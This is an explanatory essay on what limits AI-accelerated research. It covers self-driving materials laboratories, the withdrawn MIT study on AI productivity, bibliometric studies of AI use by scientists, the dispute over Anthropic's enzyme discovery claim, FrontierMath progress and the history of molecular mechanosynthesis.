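*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Berkeley system and gives a much more detailed record of what limits an automated laboratory. The system's robots work inside a sealed box of nitrogen, because moisture in the air would ruin the materials. The researchers were looking for lithium chlorides with a crystal structure called spinel that conduct lithium ions well enough to be useful in solid batteries. Between 3 November and 26 December 2025, the laboratory made and tested 352 samples.

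People designed the first 77 samples, partly to check the equipment. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 designed nearly all the others. One agent looked for odd results, suggested a cause and proposed an experiment to test it. Another looked for patterns across many samples and applied them to new combinations of metals. Late in the campaign, a Bayesian model gave the second agent 40 candidates to choose from.

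The first agent produced the best result. A mixture of lithium, manganese, scandium and chlorine had conducted poorly, at 0.046 millisiemens per centimetre, and its X-ray pattern showed traces of an unreacted ingredient. The agent raised the furnace temperature in steps from 450 to 550 °C, and a closely related mixture reached 0.144. This was sensible chemistry, although good solid electrolytes usually conduct at least several times better.

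Fei and colleagues report that the success rate for samples the agents proposed rose fourfold, from one of the first 75 (1.33%) to four of the last 75 (5.33%). If the agents had learned nothing, a split at least this favourable would still occur about 18% of the time, so the campaign is only weak evidence that they improved. None of the samples that people designed succeeded, but those samples were partly a test of the equipment, so their failure doesn't show that the agents were better than chemists.

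A smaller system at the University of Tokyo is meant to produce an explanation as well as a material. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents run 18 experiments on thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The agents kept a written account of how temperature affects the films and revised it as results came in. They found that crystals form only above a sharp temperature threshold and grow best between 650 and 690 °C. An ordinary optimiser might have found a good temperature just as quickly, but it would not have produced an account that other researchers could read and test.

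Testing proteins is much quicker than heating powders. In a project by OpenAI and the automation company Ginkgo Bioworks, a language model designed more than 36,000 different reaction mixtures for making a protein without living cells. Scientific American reports that the best mixtures cut production costs by 40% compared with a published benchmark.

| System | Experiments | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
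| PoLARIS (droplets) | 120 in 12 hours | 240, if it could keep up the pace |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo (protein mixtures) | 36,000 in six months | About 200 |
| Radical AI (alloys, company's figure) | 1,200 in six months | 6.6 |
| Berkeley nitrogen box (heated powders) | 352 in 53 days | 6.6 |

### What still takes time

The powders at Berkeley needed an average of 21 hours in the furnace. The robots took about 19 minutes to dispense the ingredients for each sample, 20 to mix them, and 37 to grind the product and prepare it for X-rays. The laboratory had two furnaces, each of which could hold six samples that needed the same heating programme. If both had been full all the time, the laboratory could have made about 730 samples in 53 days, twice as many as it did. Half-empty furnaces, faults and work done by hand could account for the difference.

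More furnaces would increase the number of samples until the robots couldn't keep up. If the robots handled one sample at a time, they could process 16 or 17 in 21 hours, so a third furnace would slightly exceed their capacity. If each workstation handled a different sample at the same time, the slowest step would limit them to about 34 samples in 21 hours, enough for nearly six furnaces.

But each sample would still take 21 hours, and the software learns only when results come back. Suppose a project needs 96 samples. Heating them one at a time takes 84 days and lets the software change its plan after every result. Heating them 12 at a time takes a week and allows seven changes of plan. With enough furnaces to heat all 96 at once, the results arrive the next day, but the software has to choose every recipe before any results come back. The OpenAI and Ginkgo project had the same limitation.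 According to AlgeriaTech's *The Experiment That Ran Itself*, the project tested its 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months, so the model could revise its plans only five times.

To shorten the wait, researchers have to change the experiment. The time that atoms need to diffuse across a grain of powder grows with the square of the grain's width, so grinding the grains to half the size cuts that part of the wait to about a quarter. Experiments with droplets and thin films are quick partly because the samples are small. To learn more from each heating cycle, Berkeley is also installing furnaces at A-Lab that track the reaction as it happens instead of measuring only the end product. Some tests can't be shortened in these ways. If engineers need to know how an alloy holds up after 1,000 hours of heat, they have to wait about six weeks or rely on a model that extrapolates from the first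 few days.

Breakdowns also waste a lot of time. When a rack jams or a sample spills at A-Lab overnight, the robots can't always recover by themselves, so a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely. Faults become more likely as procedures get longer. If a procedure has 19 robotic stages and each works 99% of the time, about one run in six will fail. A second set of robots keeps the laboratory going while someone repairs the first, but it also adds more machines that can break down.

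Contamination can be worse than a breakdown because it may go unnoticed. The chlorides used at Berkeley partly evaporate when heated, so the team put a metal lid on every crucible to keep vapour from one sample out of its neighbours. If some vapour still got through, the software would use the spoiled measurement to choose later experiments. Repeating known samples now and then can reveal contamination, but adding furnaces doesn't solve the problem.

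Measuring instruments limit what a laboratory can learn. The agents at Berkeley often suggested that the arrangement of the metal atoms explained a difference in conductivity, but the laboratory had no instrument that could check. People also had to seal every X-ray sample by hand. Fei and colleagues say that full automation was possible, but that cost, reliability and flexibility favoured leaving some steps to people. Instruments can also be difficult to connect. Materialism's *Closing the Discovery Loop with Radical AI* reports that Radical AI bought leading electron microscopes and X-ray machines, found that its software had no real access to their data, and had to build a workaround.

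The most detailed measurements often need a synchrotron or a neutron source, large shared facilities where researchers usually apply for time months in advance. Buying more robots for a laboratory doesn't shorten that wait. AI may help researchers use their allotted time better. *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Poltorak, 2026) describes an agent that sets up experiments, runs them and changes course when necessary. But for researchers to measure many more samples, governments would have to build more beamlines.

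Most automated laboratories can carry out only the procedures they were built for. Switching to a new kind of experiment takes extensive engineering, and Bai, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Self-Building Labs* (2026) that this inflexibility is now the bottleneck. Their system uses AI agents to write the controls and robot skills that a new experiment needs, test them in a simulated laboratory, and refine them on the real equipment. In one demonstration, it prepared tiny light-emitting crystals in 96 wells, in 19 robotic stages, and kept them at 60 °C for eight hours. People set the goals and approved the plans. According to its website, the project has yet to test whether reusing these skills reduces the engineering effort, so the time saved is unknown.

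| Cause of delay | Effect of more equipment | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and crystal growth | More samples a day, same wait for each | Smaller samples, finer powders |
| Handling by robots | More samples a day | Better scheduling |
| Long-term tests | More tests at once, same wait for each | Predictions from early data |
| Breakdowns | Work continues elsewhere | More reliable machines |
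| Contamination | None | Repeats of known samples |
| Queues at X-ray and neutron facilities | Shorter, if governments build beamlines | Better use of each visit |
| Narrow range of operations | Little, if the machines are all alike | Robots that can learn new procedures |

### The money and what it has bought

Governments and investors are paying for many more of these laboratories. The US government's Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, has made awards worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In December 2025, as part of the programme, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory opened a $47 million system built by Ginkgo. The National Science Foundation has separately awarded NC State $20 million over four years for a laboratory that will automate work in chemistry and materials science.

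Private companies have raised even more. Evans and Desai (2026) report in *Self-driving labs = infrastructure, not just intelligence* that Periodic Labs started with $300 million and that Lila Sciences raised $235 million to build what it calls AI Science Factories. Google DeepMind planned to open a fully automated materials laboratory in the UK in 2026, according to *The automation of scientific discovery is accelerating*.

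There is much less evidence about output. Lila says it developed an experimental cancer therapy for about 1% of the cost of the leading rival effort, but this is the company's own case study, and the therapy isn't a material. University laboratories have published clearer results. Gaulin reports in *AI-Driven Lab Discovers 3D-Printable Alloys for Extreme Heat* that a University of Toronto system for printing and testing metals found six printable alloys of nickel, cobalt and chromium. Some kept their hardness at high temperatures, or resisted oxidation, better than established materials. These improvements were measured, but the alloys still have to pass the later tests that any new alloy faces.

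Even some people who run automated laboratories expect a modest overall gain. Michael Witherell directs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which helps run A-Lab, and he says its job is to show that AI can double the pace of science. That is far less than a 100-fold speed-up, but both figures can be right if the larger one is for experiments and the smaller one is for useful results.

### Are ideas or experiments in short supply?

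Milad Abolhasani, who leads the PoLARIS team, argued in "The Lab That Learns" (*Science*, August 2026) that AI now produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, according to a summary in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Promising candidates pile up, he says, while laboratories prepare samples, run experiments and measure the results. He wants to connect instruments, robots and data in different laboratories so that each can learn from the others' results and avoid repeating their experiments. People would still set the goals and interpret the evidence. He had already called experimental validation the remaining barrier in *Accelerating the Materials Genome Initiative with Self-Driving Labs* (2025).

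Abolhasani builds automated laboratories, so he stands to benefit from this conclusion, but a simple calculation supports it. A laboratory that made and tested 25 materials a day would need about 42 years to work through the 381,000 crystals that GNoME predicted to be stable, and most of those crystals would be harder to make than an alloy.

Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of Lila, takes nearly the opposite view. He told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are "not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited", because they come from connecting parts of a field that nobody had connected before. He thinks more experiments will produce a slightly better drug but no breakthrough. Beam also has a commercial interest in his view, since Lila is building an AI for scientific reasoning.

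The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Abolhasani describes ordinary candidates, which are now extremely easy to generate, while Beam describes rare ideas that change what researchers look for. A list of 381,000 crystals can be far too long to test and still contain no such idea. If Beam is right, a better way of choosing the first hundred candidates would help more than expanding the laboratory tenfold, but the laboratory would still have to make those candidates.

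*What would it take for AI to discover penicillin* also concludes that good ideas are still the bottleneck, but it recounts a harsher criticism. A well-known electrochemistry professor told a conference panel that autonomous laboratories had never discovered anything noteworthy and by definition only interpolate, and nobody on the panel had a good answer. "Never" may be too strong now that there are results like the Toronto alloys, but nothing from these laboratories yet compares with penicillin.

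A system like PoLARIS can fairly be criticised for interpolating, since people choose its ingredients and it searches among their combinations. Interpolation can still be valuable, because much of engineering consists of finding better proportions of known ingredients. Language-model agents have more freedom, and the ones at Berkeley often added new metals to their mixtures. Penicillin, however, was discovered because Alexander Fleming investigated a contaminated dish instead of throwing it away. An agent that looks for odd results might well flag such a dish, but it could follow up only with its laboratory's instruments, and the ones at Berkeley couldn't test the agents' preferred explanation.

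## Does AI make working scientists more productive?

Most scientists work in ordinary laboratories, where AI helps them read, calculate and write but doesn't run the experiments. A November 2024 study appeared to measure how much this helps materials research, but the university where its author had worked disowned it six months later.

### The withdrawn study

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed to have data from an unnamed American company where more than 1,000 researchers developed inorganic materials such as glasses and metal alloys. According to The Decoder's *AI-supported research discovers 44% more new materials than conventional teams*, the company gave a custom AI tool to randomly chosen teams, which discovered 44% more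 new materials and filed 39% more patent applications than the other teams. The paper also claimed a 17% rise in product innovations, according to a later Decoder article, *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*.

The study looked unusually strong because the teams that got the tool were chosen at random. Companies often give a new tool to their keenest or best-funded teams first, and those teams would probably have discovered more anyway. The numbers were also plausible because they shrank from materials to patents to products, as one would expect if AI helps less with the later steps.

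According to Evotek, a technology website, a computer scientist approached MIT professors with doubts about how the tool worked and whether it could have produced the reported gains. MIT held a confidential review in February 2025 and announced the outcome on 16 May in *Assuring an accurate research record*. MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists whom the paper acknowledged, said that nobody should rely on its findings. MIT referred to misconduct but, citing student privacy, did not explain what was wrong with the data. Neither the study nor its withdrawal is evidence about whether AI helps materials scientists.

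The claim that AI-assisted researchers were making 44% more material discoveries was still circulating in January 2026, when Rock-Torcivia reported it in an article about the company Radical AI. The article credited the number to Cypris R&D Intelligence but named no underlying study. Cypris sells software for research and development teams, as Buntz (2026) describes in *How Cypris evolved from selling patent reports to agentic R&D intelligence*. The withdrawn paper is a likely source because it reported the same number for the same outcome, but nothing published confirms the connection.

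### More papers, fewer topics

Published papers provide much more evidence, although not from a randomised trial. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*. Physics World reports that these date from 1980 to 2025 and cover six fields, including physics, chemistry and materials science. A language model sorted the papers by whether they had used AI. Against a sample labelled by experts, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, which combines the share of flagged papers that had used AI with the share of AI papers that the model caught. If the two shares were equal, about one in eight flagged papers hadn't used AI, and the model missed about one in eight of the papers that had.

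According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.85 times as many citations, and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. The first two figures imply about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, so by this crude measure the extra papers don't seem to be padding. But AI adoption was also associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

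None of this shows that AI tripled anyone's output. Well-funded groups can more easily afford computing and people who know how to use it, and they publish more papers with or without AI. Identifying AI users from their publications also creates a statistical bias. Suppose half the scientists in a field write two papers each and the other half write ten. Each paper has a 10% chance of using AI, and AI has no effect on output. About 19% of the first group will have at least one AI paper, compared with 65% of the second. If a researcher counts everyone with at least one AI paper as a user, users will average 8.2 papers and non-users 4.4, so users will seem 1.9 times as productive.

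A careful analysis can correct for some of this bias, and the example doesn't show how large the bias is in the real data. Still, comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't is likely to exaggerate the benefit. The study also covers papers since 1980, and many of the AI tools in them are far less capable than current ones. It could therefore overstate how much older tools helped and still understate how much current ones can help.

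Following the same scientists over time avoids part of the selection problem. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues did this in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They used software to search about two million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024 for signs of a language model's writing, and compared authors' output before and after the first signs appeared. Output rose by about a third on the server that physicists mostly use, and by more than half on two servers for biology and the social sciences. These figures are more believable than a tripling. But scientists may start using a language model just when they have many results to write up, in which case some of the increase would have happened anyway.

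### Why more papers need not mean faster discovery

Faster writing alone could increase the number of papers a scientist publishes by about a third. Suppose a chemist spends eight months in the laboratory and four months writing for each paper. If a language model cuts the writing to one month, she finishes a paper every nine months instead of every twelve, or a third more papers a year. Even if writing took no time, she could publish only 1.5 times as many papers as before. To triple her output, she would have to spend much less time in the laboratory on each paper, either because AI had made the experiments more efficient or because she was doing fewer of them. Counting her papers would not show which had happened.

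By making writing easier, AI also makes papers harder to judge. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with complex, polished prose used to be more likely to be published, but that the relationship reversed among papers written with a language model. Editors and reviewers have therefore lost a rough sign of quality just as they have more papers to read. In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, Requarth quotes an analysis that compares producing papers faster to widening a highway when a tollbooth is causing the queue. In materials research, delays could just as easily occur at the pilot plant or the X-ray facility as at a journal.

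The narrower range of topics is a different problem. AI works best where researchers already have plenty of data, so a scientist who wants to publish quickly has good reason to move to a well-studied subject. If ten groups each leave a neglected material for a popular one, they may all publish more, while nobody studies the neglected materials. *The Thrill of Surprise*, from the University of Chicago group behind the *Nature* study, argues that existing incentives push scientists to optimise what they already know. It recommends AI that expands what scientists can observe and test as well as what they can work out. However, a 4.63% contraction is small, and concentrating on a few good problems can be sensible. The loss would be serious only if the neglected topics included the next important discovery, which nobody can know in advance.

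### What agents have contributed so far

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat AI as a tool that helps people search large numbers of combinations, and they expect its value to vary with the field and the stage of research. It offers more in biology, which has a lot of data, than in physics, where few observations contradict the existing theories. It is also better at design, as with AlphaFold, than at suggesting research questions.

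As of 2026, AI agents have helped physical scientists search for materials and run simulations. The barium platinum oxide that chemists made with a language model's help and the improved lithium chloride from the Berkeley agents both came from searching combinations of elements and conditions. Other agents can run simulations that used to need a specialist. Most assessments of these systems were written by the teams that built them, and they usually compare an agent with an earlier method or an expert's calculation, not with a team of scientists given the same time and equipment, so it is hard to say how much sooner any of these results arrived.

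### Anthropic's enzyme claim

Outside scientists have examined a recent claim from biology much more closely. The claim is also a useful test case because the agents only analysed data that others had collected, and people did all the laboratory work.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that agents running on Claude, the company's AI model, had found a previously unknown system in viruses that infect bacteria, with "only high-level direction" from its scientists. The scientists gave the agents a database of genetic sequences and five examples of what to look for: reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Exame's *Claude descobre ferramenta inédita para modificar o DNA* (2026) reports that the agents gathered more than 200,000 sequences, picked out 3,500 that might belong to new systems, and wrote reports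 on the best 20. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to the gene for an unusual enzyme, with a gene of unknown function nearby. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial system now used to edit genes. The agent counted them, measured their spacing and searched the literature for anything similar before reporting the find.

About 950 agents did this in 21 hours. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports Anthropic's estimate that an expert would need weeks or months. If that means two weeks to three months, the agents were 16 to 100 times faster at this step.

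The calculation leaves out failed searches. According to Exame, Anthropic repeated the search ten times with the same instruction, and every run missed the system because no agent looked at the right stretch of DNA. One success in eleven runs would still be quick, at about ten days of searching per find. But the first run counts as a success only because of what it found, so including it may inflate the success rate. The ten repeats alone are compatible with any rate up to about 26%, including rates close to zero. At 1%, the average find would take about three months of running time. A company with enough computing power could run many searches at once, though, and other runs might find other interesting systems.

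The agents seem to have failed mainly because of where they looked. Anthropic gave seven of its models the relevant DNA directly, and the four most capable spotted the repeats at least 90% of the time, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). When one model instead received the same DNA in files, with a set of analysis tools, its success rate fell to 32%. In 39% of its attempts, it never read a long enough stretch to see more than one repeat. This kind of weakness may be fairly easy to fix, and doing so requires no experiments.

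### Who found it first?

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which reprinted a *New York Times* article, he first came across them in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group had noticed the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement but hadn't published. They had also shared the work with Claude, including drafts of Mestre's dissertation and a manuscript. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he and others in the field had known about the systems for years.

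Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had trained its models on what he shared. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mestre later told CNN he couldn't demonstrate that the company had taken his work. He now thinks it more likely that people supplied more background knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, similarly points out that four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists, so the agents had expert guidance even if their instructions were short.

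Outsiders can't tell whether Claude had help from Mestre's work without seeing the full instructions and training data. Independent discovery is quite possible. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers described similar repeats next to a different family of enzymes, which it had found with a model trained only on DNA. But if Claude did have help, we can learn little from the 21 hours about how long the search would take in a field where nobody had yet made the discovery.

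The laboratory data came from other researchers in either case.

| Work | Kind of work | Who did it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing the genome of one of the viruses | Laboratory | Abby Korn, Jason Gill and co-workers, published in 2021 |
| Recording the RNA that such viruses produce | Laboratory | Other researchers, in 2022 |
| Noticing the repeats | Analysis | The Copenhagen group, by its own account, by 2025; Claude in 2026 |
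| Finding out what the system does | Laboratory | Nobody yet |

The 2021 paper had identified the enzyme and proposed an RNA associated with it, but didn't mention the repeats or the neighbouring gene. Infobae concludes that biology's bottleneck is no longer data but who looks at it. That fits the discovery of this pattern, since the genome had been public for five years and anyone could have spotted it, but it doesn't fit the work that comes next. Bonnie Berger, who leads a computational biology group at MIT, says scientists often find interesting patterns in sequences and that the bottleneck is working out their function through careful analysis and experiments, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude scopre un enzima simile a CRISPR*. Biologists discovered CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and took about twenty years to work out what they did.

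Anthropic's own experiments suggest that the new system might be programmable, as CRISPR is, but its function remains unknown. If finding the pattern takes a day instead of two months and the experiments still take three years, the whole project is only about 5% faster. Noticing the repeats also seems to be a small part of the work, since the Copenhagen group had noticed them more than a year earlier and was still preparing its results for publication.

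A materials scientist could use the same approach to search old X-ray patterns or microscope images for things people overlooked. The agents wouldn't have to wait for a furnace to produce new samples, and they could find materials that somebody had already made by accident. How much they could find depends on how much raw data laboratories have kept and shared. Records of materials tend to be scattered and inconsistent, while sequence databases are large, public and written in one four-letter code.

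### How much does the progress in mathematics tell us?

Mathematics shows how far AI can go in research that needs no laboratory. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard research-level problems assembled by Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

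The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems. The first set had 50. After finding errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath, Epoch AI corrected the set in June 2026, leaving 43 problems in Tier 4. The correction explains very little of the improvement. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 9% on the rest.

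No measure of progress in physical science rose nearly as much in those fourteen months. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that "biology is not maths" and that at some point a robot has to do the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. He thinks robots are still far from able to do this. The contrast between the fields partly supports his view. AI's reasoning can improve enormously in little more than a year, so if only reasoning limited the search for new materials, we should soon see many more of them.

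The absence of a jump in new materials by October 2026 is weak evidence about what the newest AI models can do for materials science. The best scores in mathematics are only weeks old, and even a laboratory that started using the newest model on the day of its release would have had time for only a few rounds of heating and testing.

Besides needing experiments, materials scientists often have to decide what to ask, and they may spend years on a compound that can't exist. The problems in FrontierMath are already chosen, precisely stated and known to have definite answers. Solving set problems also differs from making mathematical discoveries, where it can be just as hard to tell who contributed what. When OpenAI announced that it had solved a long-standing problem, a leading mathematician pointed out that he had been using the company's AI for some time to work towards a solution.

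Quick checking probably helped in mathematics in two ways. A program can compare a numerical answer with the correct one almost instantly, so a model can try many approaches to a problem and discard those that fail. Developers can also use the same checks to train the model on a huge number of problems. A chemist's AI has neither advantage when it proposes a recipe, because somebody has to heat the powders to find out whether the recipe works. This may partly explain why language models found hundreds of materials that passed computer tests but hardly any plausible recipes for making them.

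The results in mathematics don't show how much practice alone would improve the recipes. Researchers could test this by training a model on thousands of complete synthesis records, including failures, and counting how many attempts it needs to make compounds from a family absent from its training data.

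## How far has molecular manufacturing got?

Nobody has built any part of a molecular factory. But since 2025 a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, has reported performing a few of the chemical steps a factory would need, including placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface. For more than forty years before that, the idea existed mostly on paper and in simulations.

### Drexler's proposal

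K. Eric Drexler first set out the idea of molecular manufacturing in a 1981 paper, arguing that chemists who learned to design proteins could make simple molecular machines and use them to build better ones. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes in much more detail the factories that this process might eventually produce.

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide in the right way. In mechanosynthesis, a machine keeps each reactive molecule away from everything it could react with except at the chosen point. Once the bond has formed, the machine withdraws, leaving the new atoms behind, and repeats the process with another molecule.

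Such a machine has to be stiff because heat makes its parts jitter. If a tool behaves like a spring of stiffness *K*, its typical displacement along one direction is

*σ* = √(*kT*/*K*)

where *kT* is the thermal energy. Suppose two possible reaction sites are 0.25 nanometres apart, so a tool that strays by more than half that distance may react at the wrong one. At room temperature, a tool with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre has a *σ* of 0.064 nanometres and strays that far about 5% of the time. At 10 newtons per metre, *σ* is 0.020 nanometres and the tool strays that far about once in a billion times. This is why Drexler wanted to build with diamond and similarly stiff solids. Cooling the machine also reduces the jitter.

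Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle began an informal effort in 2000 to turn the proposal into a working machine. Their group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, describes on its website a factory that might fit on a desk and run on electricity and a simple gas such as propane or acetylene. Its tools would make tiny bearings and gears, probably in a vacuum, and other machines would assemble these into larger components. A single assembly line would handle very little matter, so millions would have to work in parallel. The factory would be made of the same kinds of parts it produces, so it could build a second factory. If the number of factories kept doubling, there would be about a billion after 30 doublings.

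### Smalley's and Moriarty's objections

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the buckyball, became the best-known critic of this plan. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article on the cryonics website Biostasis, summarises his two main objections. The first, which Smalley called "fat fingers", is that a reaction involves several neighbouring atoms as well as the one that moves, and a machine that controlled them all would need more fingers than could fit into such a small space. The second, "sticky fingers", is that a tool holding a reactive fragment may be unable to let go of it. In a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, Smalley added that enzymes do control reactions this precisely, but they need water and can't make most of the materials engineers want.

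Drexler replied that his machines would have no fingers. An ordinary chemical bond would attach one reactive group to the tool, and the group's shape and restricted movement would determine which reaction took place. This answers the fat-fingers objection fairly well, since the solid under construction already holds most of the neighbouring atoms in place. It answers the sticky-fingers objection less well, because when the tool pulls away, either the group's bond to the tool or its bond to the surface has to break, and researchers would have to show for each tool that the right bond breaks.

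Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves molecules on surfaces, raised more practical problems in 2004. One of Freitas and Merkle's schemes required two molecular tools to meet tip to tip, and he asked how anyone would find one with the other. A good microscope tip took a lot of time and patience to prepare, and many of his experiments had failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip. He called even the most basic reaction in the scheme "practically near-impossible" in correspondence that titotal quotes. But he thought the research was worth doing and later joined it.

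In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed the government's nanotechnology programme at the request of Congress, and neither endorsed molecular manufacturing nor ruled it out. In passages that the Nanofactory Collaboration quotes, the review committee doubted that molecules could assemble themselves into complex products in large quantities, because the chance of an error grows with the number of parts. It also found it hard to predict how fast, accurate or efficient a more controlled system could be, and knew of no verifiable experiments that would support a forecast. The Collaboration reads this as an explicit recommendation to pursue the work, but the wording it quotes says only that experiments would be "appropriate" for finding out what such systems could do.

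### Ten months on diamond

The Nanofactory Collaboration hoped to make its first diamond structures, assemble complex ones and run the process in parallel by 2023, and to sell nanofactories by 2030. It had very little money. It estimated that participants contributed time and equipment worth about $200,000 a year until 2007 and $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010. Most of the work was therefore computational. By September 2007 the group had designed nine tools and calculated 65 reaction sequences for making diamond, carbon nanotubes and the tools themselves.

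This programme produced the germanium-tipped tool that failed four times out of five in one simulation and never in a later one. Calculations for the tool show why sticky fingers were a serious problem. When the tool's carbon touched the diamond, the energy fell by about 3 eV. Pulling the tool away then took about 1 eV more if the carbon stayed on the diamond than if it came back with the tool. A version with silicon in place of germanium failed every time. The simulations also suggested that two of the tools would fuse if their tips met, and that a tool could ruin itself by pulling hydrogen off its neighbour.

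Moriarty's group started work in October 2008 with about $3 million in funding. After ten months on diamond, it had only a few poorly resolved images and switched to silicon. Moriarty told titotal that diamond's hardness was a large part of the trouble. His team used an atomic force microscope (AFM), which senses the force between a very fine tip and a surface. If the tip loses its sharp end on silicon, a researcher can push it gently into the surface or apply a voltage, and silicon atoms form a new end. Diamond is too hard for this, so the researcher has to move the tip to a metal sample, restore it there and move it back, which can be frustratingly slow.

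Clean diamond surfaces also take a lot of work to prepare. Silicon only has to be heated to about 1,200 °C by running a current through it and then left to cool, which routinely gives large, atomically flat areas. Without good images of diamond, the team couldn't tell whether a tool had left carbon behind, so it couldn't usefully begin testing the reactions. On silicon, it did use the tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch, which showed mechanical control of chemical bonds, though the tip didn't add any atoms.

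### A molecule as both microscope tip and tool

The Collaboration's papers stopped in 2011, and patent applications replaced them. Damian Allis, a chemist who had worked on the diamond simulations and later joined CBN, describes this history in *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, a post on the Somewhereville blog about CBN's first preprint. The preprint appeared in August 2025 and dealt with getting molecular tools to stand upright on silicon. The test molecule was one germanium atom with four short arms, each ending in iodine. Three arms bond to the silicon and the fourth points upwards. Removing the fourth arm's iodine exposes a reactive carbon atom.

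The next step was a new way to use a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM). An ordinary STM moves a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a flat surface. Electrons cross the gap, and the current changes so sharply with distance that it can reveal single atoms. Researchers have also used the tip to push atoms since about 1990. But they rarely know which atoms are at its end, and those atoms can change during an experiment, so the tip is an unreliable chemical tool.

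Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues reversed the arrangement in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025). The moving part is a silicon pyramid 0.2 millimetres tall. Heating it at 1,200 °C for five minutes cleans its point and blunts it into a flat terrace tens of nanometres across. The sharp points are molecules standing on the silicon wafer below. Each molecule has three legs, a small diamond-like cage with a germanium atom at the top, and two carbon atoms that stick up from the germanium under a cap of iodine. When the pyramid passes over a molecule, current flows through the molecule and produces an image of the pyramid's end. The molecule acts as a fine microscope tip whose structure chemists already know, and it can also react with the surface it images.

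The team first used this arrangement to remove single hydrogen atoms from the pyramid. When the molecule is far away, an energy barrier of about 1.2 eV holds the hydrogen in place, and at 4 K (four degrees above absolute zero) the hydrogen essentially never has enough thermal energy to cross it. As the molecule approaches, the barrier shrinks to zero, and the hydrogen moves to the molecule because its energy is about 2 eV lower there. The transfer worked in 27 of 28 trials.

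Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same molecule to add atoms. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The team evaporates the molecules onto a bare silicon wafer. The upright ones look tallest in the images, and the team uses only those.
2. It covers the end of the pyramid with hydrogen, which makes the silicon there unreactive, and works at 4 K.
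3. Voltage pulses knock two hydrogen atoms off a chosen spot on the pyramid. This leaves two reactive silicon atoms facing each other across a trough between rows.
4. Away from that spot, a higher voltage strips the iodine from a molecule and exposes a reactive carbon atom.
5. The team lines up the molecule with the middle of the trough, sets the voltage to zero, brings the two surfaces together and pulls them apart. It then takes an image. If nothing has changed, it tries again 0.05 nanometres deeper.
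6. Once the carbon is close enough, it bonds to one of the silicon atoms. According to simulations, the carbon–germanium bond breaks as the surfaces separate, and the carbon pair tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom.
7. The team moves to an unused molecule and takes a sharper image of the result.

Electricity prepares the site and the tool, but the transfer is purely mechanical. The molecule loses its carbon, so each placement uses up one tool.

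Repeating the procedure produced an X made of nine two-carbon units, or 18 carbon atoms. The team also pressed fresh tools against units already in place, which formed new carbon–carbon bonds and extended the units into chains of four atoms. The most complicated structure for which the team reported yields was two of these chains side by side.

| Operation | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
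|---|---|---|---|
| Place one two-carbon unit | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second unit beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one unit to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other unit to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

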